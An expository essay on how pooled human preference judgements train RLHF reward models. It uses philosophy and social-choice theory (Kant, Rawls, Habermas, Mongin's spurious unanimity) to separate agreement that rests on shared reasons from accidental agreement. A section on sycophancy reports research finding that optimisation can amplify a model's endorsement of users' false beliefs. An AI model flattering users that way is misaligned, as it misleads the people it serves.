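# Essential and accidental agreement in pooled human preference data

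## How pooled human judgements train a reward model, and what agreement can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of the models' replies. Developers hire raters to compare replies, pool the comparisons, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. They then train the language model to write replies that score well.

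When most raters prefer the same reply, their agreement sometimes reflects what people want, and developers usually take it as evidence of that. But it can also come from who was in the rater pool, how the task was worded, beliefs the raters happened to hold, or luck. Philosophers, economists, survey researchers and machine-learning researchers have all worked, under different names, on how to tell agreement that rests on something people share from agreement that one group merely happens to show.

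### From comparisons to a trained model

People recognise a good reply far more easily than they can write down what makes it good. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason for learning from comparisons instead of written rules.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. First, developers start with a language model that can answer questions rather than merely continue a text. Second, raters read a prompt with two replies and pick the better one, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of the language model, make it output one score per reply, and adjust it until the preferred reply in each pair tends to score higher. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance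 of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. Third, the language model writes many replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Some of the detail in raters' judgements is lost before training. Lambert notes that even when raters used an eight-point scale, developers reduced the answers to a binary signal. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects also record only the majority's choice, so 55 votes in 100 produce the same label as 95.

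RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two methods used alongside it. One is rewards that a program can verify, which are common in mathematics and coding. The other is rubrics, which split quality into explicit criteria for an AI judge to assess. Raters' preferences matter most for qualities these methods don't cover, such as tone and tact, which have no answer key.

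Pooling rests on an assumption that developers rarely state. Halpern and colleagues describe it as the view that raters are interchangeable, that they all respond to one shared intuition about good replies, and that any conflict between them is noise around a common truth. On that view, adding raters averages out the noise. Jha (2026) points out in *Whose Gold?* that the creators of MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, did state a version of this assumption when they assumed no variability among raters of the same type. Much training data cannot be used to test the assumption. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats one label per comparison as typical of RLHF, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that in many public datasets no two raters judged the same replies. In such data nobody has observed any agreement, and developers take one person's answer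 as a sample of everyone's.

The value of agreement also depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or their community's views, or have the authority to decide, like a small representative legislature. High agreement is reassuring if raters are judging what the developers want or what is true. If they are there to represent a varied population or decide on its behalf, Coyne argues, there is no particular reason to expect agreement, and developers should not use it as a check on quality.

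### Ninety raters out of a hundred

In a hypothetical comparison, a user writes that a scan has found advanced cancer and asks what happens now. One reply opens with survival figures and lists the treatments. The other acknowledges the shock, asks how much the user wants to know, and then goes through the treatments more slowly. Of 100 raters, 90 prefer the gentler reply. At least five explanations could explain this result.

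The hopeful explanation for the agreement is that each of the 90 wanted a frightened patient to suffer no more than necessary and judged that the gentler reply would help. Other people with the same concern, looking at the same facts, would probably choose the same way.

Or perhaps the raters all came from one culture, where good manners require people to soften bad news. Raters from a place where patients expect the figures first might split evenly, or reverse the result. Developers sometimes narrow a pool on purpose. Coyne reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI project that set the pattern for RLHF, counted it against prospective raters if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. When raters are chosen that way, they agree partly because of how they were chosen.

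Length may also explain the choice. Lambert illustrates style with a user who is panicking about a presentation, and the warm reply is 48 words long, while the blunt one is 24. A rater who mistakes length for effort will pick the warm reply there and the gentle reply here. The reward model cannot determine from such pairs which feature led to the choice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a related problem: when the training data mixed opposite preferences, reward models tended to learn spurious cues such as text format.

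The 90 raters might instead have held opposite beliefs about the prognosis. Suppose 45 thought the cancer was treatable and chose the gentler reply to keep the user's spirits up through treatment. If they had thought it hopeless, they would have wanted plain figures so that the user could put their affairs in order. The other 45 thought it was hopeless and chose the gentler reply because they saw no use in figures. If they had thought it treatable, they would have wanted the facts first so that the user could choose a treatment. If the prompt had stated the true prognosis, whichever it was, half of the raters would have switched to the other reply. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin named this pattern spurious unanimity.

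If a hundred raters each tossed a fair coin, the gentler reply would get 90 or more votes only about 1.5 times in $10^{17}$, so chance alone cannot plausibly explain a majority this large. But random answers can add votes to a majority. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research showing that people often answer without holding an opinion. If 80 raters prefer the gentler reply and another 20 guess and split evenly, the result is also 90 to 10. Real comparisons seldom have a hundred raters, though. MultiPref has four for each pair of replies, and four raters would be unanimous one time in eight even if the wider population were evenly divided.

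Chance also inflates raw agreement when one answer dominates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four AI judges agreed 84.3 per cent of the time on whether a response was faithful to its sources. However, 86 per cent of the responses carried the label "fully supported", and two judges applying that label at random at the same rate would both choose it 74 per cent of the time. For this reason, Kraus and Kroll (2025) prefer chance-corrected measures to plain percentages in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*.

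### Essential and accidental agreement

Essential agreement would survive a change of people, wording and information, and rests on reasons the parties share. Accidental agreement comes from who answered, the wording of the question, what the raters happened to believe, or chance. In the diagnosis example, only the shared concern for the patient would make the majority's agreement essential. In real majorities, some raters are probably moved by concern and others by length, so agreement can be more or less essential.

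These are working definitions, and related work draws different distinctions. Kraus and Kroll separate signal from noise, mainly in raters' disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues sort individual answers into genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artefacts, and non-attitudes (answers from people with no opinion). Neither scheme applies directly to a majority. Ninety genuine preferences can still agree by accident if they rest on opposite beliefs.

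Essential agreement is both robust and grounded, but agreement can have one property without the other. Agreement is robust if it would persist under change, and grounded if something the parties share explains it. The best candidate for what they share is a basic desire, one that people hold for its own sake, such as the desire to avoid pain. A preference for one reply over another is not basic, since it depends on beliefs about what the reply will do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as the foundation of alignment, and IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, observes that kinds of preference differ in how far they reflect human needs and desires.

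A preference for long replies could be robust without being grounded. If people everywhere were swayed by length, the majority would favour longer replies whatever the pool of raters, but they would share a weakness, and few would give length as a reason for their choice. Agreement can also be grounded without being robust. If all the raters share a concern for the patient and then learn that the user is a physician who wants the numbers, most may switch to the blunter reply because the same concern now favours it.

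### Why the difference matters

A reward model has to generalize beyond the judgements it was trained on, whereas a committee's vote need only decide the case in front of it. Halpern and colleagues say the model must generalize from the replies in the raters' comparisons to unseen replies, from curated prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a much broader population of users.

Training then magnifies whatever the scores contain. In the idealised case where training reaches its optimum, the chance of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ becomes

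$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of optimisation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a split of 90 to 10 corresponds to a score gap of about 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), so training multiplies the odds of the gentler reply by $9^{\beta}$. A language model that began by writing the two replies equally often would choose the gentler one 90 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.9 per cent of the time at $\beta = 3$. The ten dissenting raters have all but vanished from the output.

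In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this process increases sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They proved that weak optimisation increases it if, among the replies the starting model would write, those that endorse the belief score higher on average than those that correct it. They traced such a gap to bias in raters' choices, which optimisation amplifies but does not create. There is little to amplify where the starting model almost never endorses the false belief.

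The reason behind the 90 votes therefore also affects conversations unrelated to the cancer patient's. If raters were rewarding length, users get longer replies about tax forms too, and if they were following one culture's manners, users from other cultures get those manners. Even essential agreement doesn't guarantee good replies, because the raters may have acted from concern while the reward model learned only gentleness. A physician who wants numbers would then get a gentle preamble.

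Strong optimisation can break agreement that was solid under moderate optimisation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on humanity's long-run future, notes that people with different theories of well-being agree that health is valuable because it promotes what nearly every theory values, but a life optimised purely for pleasure would look very different from one optimised for satisfied preferences. Something similar could happen with a reward for gentleness. A fairly gentle reply can still be candid, so raters who care about either quality can accept it, but a reply optimised much harder for gentleness might leave out the prognosis altogether.

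### Four tests

The size of a majority doesn't show why people agree. To find out, researchers have to test the agreement. They can change the people, the question or the information to see whether it is robust. The most direct way to find out whether it is grounded is to ask people for their reasons.

Changing the people means showing the same two replies to a different pool of judges. MultiPref allows this on a small scale, because two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. Among the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, Jha found that the two pairs chose opposite winners in 9.2 per cent. With only two people in each pool, some of those reversals may reflect chance in who was picked rather than a difference between experts and crowd workers.

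Changing the question can mean rewording it, swapping the order of the replies, trimming them to equal length, or asking again. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic framing result that people choose differently when they read of a 90 per cent survival rate than when they read of a 10 per cent mortality rate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0 per cent of 75 cases. They repeated their choice more often when they had first called a reply much better (73.9 per cent) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6 per cent). Instructions are also part of the question. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a university team that sought high agreement in coding television violence. Its coders agreed with one another, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series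 *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which hardly any viewer would have done.

Changing the information means correcting a belief or supplying a missing fact. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A majority formed this way should disappear once the raters learn the right answer. Similarly, Forethought points out that some disagreements are really about facts. For example, two people may differ over legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A changed choice does not always count against the raters, because people who care about a patient ought to change their choice when they learn something that matters to the patient.

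Asking raters for their reasons can reveal that they interpret a word differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater with a fixed reading of the word will answer consistently, so retesting cannot reveal the difference. But the reason people give for a choice may not be what moved them. People also have an incentive to say what others say. Forethought notes this about moral opinion generally, and the incentive must be stronger for a rater whose job depends on agreeing. Stated reasons therefore need to be checked against behaviour. For example, a rater who says she chose the gentler reply for the patient's sake should still choose it when both replies are the same length.

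## Philosophical arguments about when agreement has authority

Showing that an agreement is robust to changes in the people, the wording or the information doesn't establish that anyone ought to act on it, or that developers may build it into a system that other people will use. Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about when agreement has that authority.

### Kant on complete unanimity

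Immanuel Kant considered the extreme case, in which everybody agrees. In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he looked for practical laws, principles that bind the will of every rational being in every case. The desire for happiness seems like a good source for such a law, since everybody has it.

Kant argues that the desire for happiness can't supply a practical law. Every finite rational being wants to be happy, because it has needs. But "happiness" is only a general name for whatever satisfies a given person, which depends on that person's own feelings of pleasure and pain. These feelings differ between people, and in one person over time, whereas a law must give everyone the same principle. Kant then supposes that all finite rational beings agree completely about what gives them pleasure and pain, and about how to get the one and avoid the other. They still couldn't make a law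 of their agreement, "for this unanimity itself would be only contingent". We could know of it only through experience, which can't provide the necessity a law requires. The only necessity left would be physical, as when we yawn because we see others yawn, without having a reason to.

He adds that a universal desire needn't produce harmony. Francis I of France supposedly pledged to want whatever Charles V wanted, but both wanted Milan, and each wanted it for himself. Pooled comparisons can hide the same kind of conflict. Two raters who each want an assistant to take their side in a quarrel will both prefer the reply that sides with its user, but they will want opposite replies if they quarrel with each other.

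In the diagnosis example, 90 of 100 raters prefer the gentler of two replies to a user with advanced cancer. Even if all of humanity shared that preference, Kant wouldn't have considered it a moral law. He believed in a duty to help others, but he based duties on the form of a principle, not on the sympathy that people happen to feel. In his example, a man whose principle is to increase his fortune by every safe means holds a deposit, and its owner has died without leaving a record of it. If everyone could deny a deposit that nobody can prove, nobody would make deposits, so the principle would defeat itself as a universal law. A similar argument might count against comforting the patient with a false prognosis, because if every adviser did that, good news would comfort nobody. The argument doesn't help anyone choose between two truthful replies that differ in pace. Hegel objected that a world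 without deposits contains no contradiction unless people already care about having them.

Developers rarely need a law for all rational beings. Kant says it would be better to admit only "counsels for the service of our desires" than to promote contingent principles to laws, and developers want roughly that kind of counsel from raters. A narrower point from his argument still applies, which is that adding more people who agree doesn't change what kind of agreement it is.

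### Stability, reasons and explanation

Later philosophers mostly asked for less than Kant did. They wanted to know what makes one agreement among human beings better than another.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls contrasts two ways that citizens who disagree about religion and morality can live under the same principles of justice. In a modus vivendi, each side accepts the terms because it can't do better. His example is the Catholics and Protestants of the sixteenth century. Both held that a ruler should uphold the true faith, so each tolerated the other only while it was too weak to do otherwise. In an overlapping consensus, each side accepts the principles as right according to its own doctrine, and would still accept them if it became stronger. One can therefore tell the two apart by asking what would happen if the balance of power changed. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial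 Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, takes from Rawls the further condition that people must still endorse the principles after seeing them in practice.

Raters work under a balance of power too. A rater who picks the gentler reply because the developers drop raters who disagree with them has made a truce, and may choose differently once the penalty is gone. Suppose instead that one rater believes she has a religious duty to comfort the sick, another thinks that respecting patients means letting them set the pace, and a third feels sympathy for the patient. All three would choose the reply that lets the patient set the pace, and they would still choose it if someone else ran the project.

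These three raters are a problem for the working definition of essential agreement, which requires shared reasons. They share a principle but not its foundations, and Rawls accepts this. Yet in Mongin's spurious unanimity, the two groups of 45 with opposite beliefs about the prognosis also agreed for different reasons. The difference is probably whether anyone can settle the underlying dispute. A doctor can look up the prognosis, and half of those raters will then switch. The religious question can't be settled that way, and Rawls doesn't expect free people ever to agree on it, so the three raters' agreement is fairly stable. The two groups of 45 also agree only on a single reply, whereas the three raters support a principle that covers many cases. "Shared reasons" should therefore mean the principle people act on, not everything they would say to defend it.

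In a 1995 exchange with Rawls, Jürgen Habermas objected that an overlapping consensus might show only that people accept certain principles, not that the principles deserve acceptance. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he distinguishes a consensus, which rests on reasons that convince all the parties in the same way, from a compromise, which each party can accept for its own reasons. In his view, a consensus has authority if people could reach it by argument in a discussion where nobody with something relevant to contribute is excluded, everyone has an equal chance to speak and means what they say, and only the better argument moves them.

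Raters each read the two replies and vote alone, without arguing with one another, so by Habermas's standard their 90 votes are an agreement that merely exists. If they discussed their votes, they would quickly drop length as a reason and find out within minutes that they held opposite beliefs about the prognosis. Preferences about manners are harder to assess. A rater who says "That's how we do it here" gives no reason to someone from a place where patients expect the figures first, but one who says "People who hear a survival rate in the first sentence take in nothing after it" does, if the claim is true.

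But people in real discussions also agree because they defer to a confident speaker or run out of time. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), which concerns AI assistants and contested opinions, distinguishes revising a view for reasons from revising it to appease someone, and argues that users should be able to tell which an assistant has done. Anyone who ran a discussion among raters would need to make the same distinction, and frequent remarks like "good point" in the transcript wouldn't be enough to show why raters changed their views. The problem also arises for the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups to endorse.

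In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams considers what explains an agreement. If scientists converge on an answer, the best explanation may be that the way things are has guided them to it. Williams allowed that human beings might one day converge on a single ethical outlook, but he thought that convergence couldn't be explained in the same way.

The 90 votes mix the two kinds. The raters agree partly on a prediction, that a frightened person takes in more when bad news comes slowly. If that is true, and the raters believe it because they have seen it happen, then the facts explain their agreement. They also agree that the patient's distress matters, and Williams would explain that agreement by human sympathy and upbringing. He wouldn't have called the judgement a mistake for that reason, but the explanation gives no reason to expect the same judgement from people,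 or other beings, with different sympathies. His question suits the reward model's problem better than the other two criteria do, because each explanation for the 90 votes leads to a different prediction about the next pool of raters.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress* that a person can't tell from inside a culture which of its principles other cultures share. They use Michael Walzer's distinction between a "thin" morality of widely shared principles, such as preventing harm, and the "thick" moralities of particular communities, which include local ideas of duty, honour and piety. People grow up with both, and their neighbours punish breaches of important and silly rules in the same way, so following a rule doesn't reveal whether cooperation depends on it. A rater who feels that it is cruel to open with the figures may be reporting a universal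 concern or a local custom, and she can't tell which from the feeling. If that is right, researchers will have to ask people in other cultures as well as asking raters for their reasons.

### Whether ideal reasoners would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith claims that fully rational people would all want the same things done in the same circumstances, whatever they had wanted at first. By his definition, fully rational people have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly, which includes revising their desires until they form a coherent and unified set. He thinks the idea of a reason depends on this convergence. If one person's fully rational self would want the patient told gently and another's wouldn't, the difference must come from the desires they happened to start with, which he considers too arbitrary to give anyone a reason. He finds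 some encouragement in history, since moral argument has won people over before, as it did on slavery. Where disputes persist, he suspects that something has blocked the argument, such as deference to a traditional authority.

Sharon Street thinks that people's conclusions about value always depend on where they start. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) she argues that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. If humans had evolved more as lions did, males might feel that they had reason to kill another male's offspring. This is awkward for anyone who believes that some values hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. If selection had nothing to do with those values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people believed in the right ones. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value, but a simpler explanation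 is that ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not any independent truth supported their values. In later work Street accepts that a person's reasons depend on the values that person starts from, so an ideally coherent Caligula who wanted above all to make others suffer would have reason to do it.

The question is then whether correct deliberation is powerful enough to overcome different starting points, and ordinary observation doesn't settle it. Disagreement is weak evidence against Smith because, as *Bounded Morality* (2026) points out, people with the same underlying values can disagree persistently if they spend limited attention differently, some on distinguishing more of those affected and others on tracing the consequences further. The ten raters who preferred the blunter reply may care about the patient as much as the other ninety do, and have thought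 ahead to the will that needs signing. Agreement is also weak evidence for Smith, since all the raters are human and Street would expect creatures with one evolutionary history to agree on a good deal.

The desire to avoid pain, the standard example of a basic desire, may be universal among humans without being necessary for minds in general. Street takes pain to be a sensation that a creature unreflectively treats as a reason to make the sensation stop. On that account, any mind that feels pain wants to avoid it, but a mind need not feel pain.

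Whether such a desire counts as essential depends on what the agreement is for. A desire that all humans share is as good for training a chatbot as one that all minds must share, since the users are human.

Human agreement isn't enough to predict what an AI system would come to value if nobody forced values on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes two ways its values might match ours anyway. Moral truths might be objective in the way mathematical truths are, so that an AI could discover them and follow them whether or not its designers approved. Or the AI might adopt as its own the moral values that evolved in humans. If Street is right, the first route is closed, and the second depends on whether the AI has some reason to adopt what humans happen to have inherited. Human agreement also isn't enough to decide how to treat animals, or artificial minds if there are any, because even a unanimous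 survey of human desires would leave out those most affected.

A desire doesn't gain authority by being universal among humans either. If length sways everyone, a taste for length is as universal as a dislike of pain. On Street's view, people can tell the two apart without appealing to independent truths about value, because they can judge any one of their values by the standards of the others. Most people who learned that they chose replies for their length would want to correct for it, but few would want to lose their dislike of pain after learning that it came from natural selection.

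Universal desires may also be less useful than they seem. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier paper from Leibo's group, notes that some researchers consider stopping AI from killing every human a goal minimal enough to be uncontroversial, since all humans have an incentive to avoid dying. Leibo and colleagues reply that many cultures rank sacred values above survival, and that even people who agree on preventing extinction must still decide what sacrifices to accept and which parts of human life to preserve.

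### Acting on what people would want

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) comes closest to a rule for acting only on essential agreement. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for would not get him what he wants. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up together for longer. The AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. He deliberately required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

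In the cancer patient's case, the AI would work out what the raters would choose if they knew the prognosis and had thought it through. They would presumably still care about the patient, but the two groups of 45 would no longer agree, so the AI would have no agreement to act on.

*Positive Alignment* (2026) restates the case for extrapolation, which is that people's present wishes are probably confused, biased, ignorant and inconsistent. But it doesn't assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint, and aims at nearer goals that many actors pursue. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that it is far from clear how to extrapolate in practice. Nobody has observed this idealised humanity, so developers would have to start from present data and a theory of which changes count as improvements. If one culture's manners have shaped the data, they may well shape the extrapolation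 too.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also objects that extrapolated wishes are still only wishes. If idealised humanity approved of a kind lie, an AI that followed its wishes would deceive people, and might tell a cancer patient that all was well. The paper proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that no wishes can override, arguing that almost any set of goals needs these things to succeed. This is an appealing way to get agreement among people who share no goals, and it might extend to minds unlike ours. But if idealised people could favour a kind lie, their goals don't always require honesty, and an absolute ban on such lies needs a further reason.

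### Fair principles and negotiated standards

Gabriel looks for principles for AI that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. He doesn't think developers should look for the true moral theory and put it into machines, because even someone who had found it couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and reasoning alone. Building it into powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it on people who disagree. He considers three ways to find fair principles.

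One proposal is a worldwide overlapping consensus, most likely on human rights. Writers in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions have each justified human rights in their own terms. Gabriel sees a trade-off between duties not to harm people, which have wide support but give designers little guidance, and rights to goods such as health care, which would guide designers better but have much less support.

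Gabriel is also cautious about the agreement that already exists in AI ethics. Jobin and colleagues (2019) analysed 84 documents and reported a global convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Gabriel asks whether such words are placeholders that hide disagreement. For example, people may all endorse fairness, while some apply it only to procedures and others also to who gains and who loses. Companies produced the largest share of the 84 documents, and few came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Much of the convergence may therefore come from vague wording and from who wrote the documents, which are also two reasons raters agree by accident.

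Gabriel's second suggestion is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. He thinks they would probably want AI to be safe, and might also want human control and some priority for the worst off. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the patient who wants figures or the patient who dreads them would probably choose an assistant that asks first, as the gentler reply does. But Rawls himself observed that because the parties don't know how they differ, they all reason alike, and one person's choice can stand for everyone's. Their agreement isn't accidental, but only because the thought experiment removes whatever they might disagree about, so its authority has to come from the fairness of the set-up.

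The remaining option is to add up people's views or hold a vote. Impossibility theorems show that no rule for combining individual rankings of outcomes into a collective one satisfies several mild conditions at once. A vote, unlike a thought experiment, can show that people have actually endorsed a principle. But Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices.

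*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, reaches a similar position by criticising pooled preferences themselves. They argue that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things and not the proper target. A rater is also usually judging whether a reply is good of its kind, such as a helpful or harmless reply, rather than reporting what she would like for herself. A tally of such judgements needn't track anyone's welfare. If most raters are insensitive to a certain kind of discrimination, a model trained on their verdicts will do harm. One remedy the paper considers is to choose raters from the people the harm would affect most directly, who also tend to know more about it.

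The four want the people affected to negotiate standards for each role that an AI system fills, with one set for assistants, say, and another for self-driving cars. For the cancer patient, the parties might settle on an assistant that never states a false prognosis and lets the patient decide how much to hear. They could agree on that even if only some of them would want the figures for themselves. The four argue that norms like these are far easier to agree on than a complete ranking of outcomes, and that they don't require developers to be selfless, since largely self-interested parties can all gain from them. But if everyone complies only while they benefit, the standard is what Rawls calls a modus vivendi, and it could fail when one party stops gaining. The four lean towards a stricter condition, under which developers must justify a system's goals to each person affected on grounds that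 nobody could reasonably reject.

If the parties fail to agree, the paper suggests that each can run its own system wherever that system hardly affects anyone else. Where it does affect others, people still have an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, and may at least agree on minimal safety standards. Developers can also use norms that people would agree to if they bargained, but this brings back the problem with extrapolation, because someone has to predict the bargain. A language model could draft one, but *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may write text that hides a real disagreement, or use abstractions that leave open whose interests should give way.

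### Living with disagreement

Leibo and colleagues doubt that there is an underlying agreement to find. They reject the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at a single correct set of beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which geometers can replace and still have a consistent geometry. They also doubt that it is true, because some disagreements persist despite more education, information or time to think. Societies hold together anyway, through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, and they advise fitting AI into that patchwork. Developers would give systems more context about where they are used and keep updating them. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, and many overlapping bodies would share authority. A hospital whose patients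 expect the figures first could then have an assistant that begins with the figures, without anyone having to decide which reply humanity prefers.

Part of this criticism does not apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. Under his rule, an AI acts where extrapolated wishes cohere, and they need not cohere everywhere, or even often. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that careful versions admit great uncertainty about what people would want. Their deeper objection is to ranking an imagined, idealised humanity above actual people, whose dissent then looks like an error to filter out. This objection holds no matter how little the idealised people agree on.

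Their evidence is less secure. A disagreement that persists after more schooling might still disappear under ideal reflection, and *Bounded Morality* describes how people with the same values could go on disagreeing. They also say that they generally reject the distinction between fact and opinion, yet they separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible values. Understanding the 90 votes requires that separation, because a doctor can tell the raters the prognosis but not how much honesty should weigh against comfort.

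Leibo and colleagues deny that their view permits everything. They accept some limits, such as the condemnation of war crimes, but regard these too as historically contingent norms, which people defend because they protect pluralism. Kant would object that a contingent agreement can't serve as a law. They would probably agree, but not see this as a problem for their view. A more practical difficulty is that a community that sets its own norms for AI can override its dissenters, just as 90 raters can outvote ten. Gabriel points out that wide support within a society doesn't make an oppressive practice acceptable.

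*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that the answer lies in how an assistant conducts a conversation. Drawing on Isaiah Berlin, Williams and the later Rawls, it argues that real conflicts of value should stay visible. An assistant shouldn't just mirror the user's opinion on a contested question, and it should be able to maintain a different view under pressure. Giving replies in the same proportions as raters preferred them wouldn't achieve this. If an assistant gave the gentler reply to 90 of every 100 patients and the blunter one to the other 10, no patient would learn that the raters had disagreed.

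## Formal results on agreeing for different reasons

Welfare economists usually assume that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. They call this the Pareto principle. The weak version covers only cases where every person strictly prefers the same option. The strong version adds that society should be indifferent when everyone is, and should prefer an option when some people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Developers who pool raters' comparisons rely on a similar assumption, that a reply deserves the higher score if every rater chose it.

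### Mongin's objection

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that the Pareto principle is far too broad because it doesn't distinguish people who agree for the same reasons from people who agree for opposite ones. He wrote the paper in 1997, and other economists took up the idea long before a journal published the paper. He assumes that everyone involved is reflective and can defend their choice, so the problem doesn't come from carelessness or irrationality.

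Mongin thinks much of the principle's appeal comes from two other ideas. One is that citizens are entitled to decide for themselves, but a vote isn't a preference. People may elect a candidate unanimously even though some of them prefer another and are voting tactically. The other is that society should do whatever makes everyone better off, but people can prefer things that are bad for them, like a smoker who would be better off stopping. Without these two ideas, the principle rests only on people's preferences, which may be no more than tastes.

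He then makes three claims about an observer who has to rank options for society. The observer needs reasons for the ranking, people's preferences between the options are not in themselves such reasons, and the observer may draw only on those preferences and people's reasons for them. If people's reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for ranking the options, so the agreement counts neither for nor against the option everybody chose.

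If every user of an assistant prefers short paragraphs, developers need to know why in order to predict what the same users would like in a contract or a bedtime story, and a reward model has to make predictions of that kind all the time. The second claim is still the easiest to resist, because developers hardly need to know the reason before they shorten the paragraphs.

Mongin's main example is a bridge between two countries, L and T. L is poor, with old crafts and simple farming that does little harm to the environment, while T is growing and Westernising fast. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of L want it. Some of them expect it to swamp L with goods, people and techniques from T, which they welcome because they think the old way of life is backward. The rest love the old way of life and expect T's businessmen to ignore such a small country, so they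 think the bridge will only add a little convenience. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation shouldn't treat that as a case for building it, because one of the groups will be disappointed whatever happens.

### A worked case

The same pattern can arise with only two people and one uncertain event, $E$. Act $a$ produces outcome $c$ if $E$ happens and outcome $c'$ if it doesn't, and act $b$ does the reverse. Person 1 thinks $E$ is likely and wants $c$, while Person 2 thinks $E$ is unlikely and wants $c'$. An act's value to each person is the sum of the values they place on its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability they assign to it.

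| | Probability of $E$ | Value of $c$ | Value of $c'$ | Worth of $a$ | Worth of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Person 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Beliefs and values averaged separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Person 2 with person 1's values | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both people strongly prefer $a$, and by the same margin. But if an observer averages their beliefs and their values separately, the two acts tie, because the preference for $a$ came entirely from their disagreements cancelling out.

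The last row gives person 2 the same values as person 1. Now both want $c$, but person 1 chooses $a$ and person 2 chooses $b$, because they still disagree about $E$. Anyone who recorded only their choices would find complete agreement when they wanted opposite things and complete disagreement when they wanted the same thing. Neither surface agreement nor shared desires therefore implies the other.

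Averaging people's beliefs and values can also reverse a unanimous choice. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel at dawn. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he puts his chance of winning above five in six, or about 83 per cent. Both put it at 85 per cent or more. If they are equally confident, the average belief gives each an even chance. Whichever man wins, the average value is −2, so the duel is worse than no duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that this proves the duel wrong.

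Spurious unanimity doesn't require such strong disagreement about the facts. Suppose two people give an event $F$ probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55, so both think it more likely than not. Both also expect a spinner to land on red 87 per cent of the time, whether or not $F$ happens. The first person then gives "$F$ and red" a probability of 0.52, and the second gives it 0.48. If they also want opposite outcomes, they will agree spuriously on a bet about that combination. Mongin showed that in Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, there are infinitely many such cases whenever people's beliefs differ at all and they rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite ways. But the theory lets people compare every conceivable act, while raters compare only the replies developers show them, so we need experiments to find out how often raters agree spuriously.

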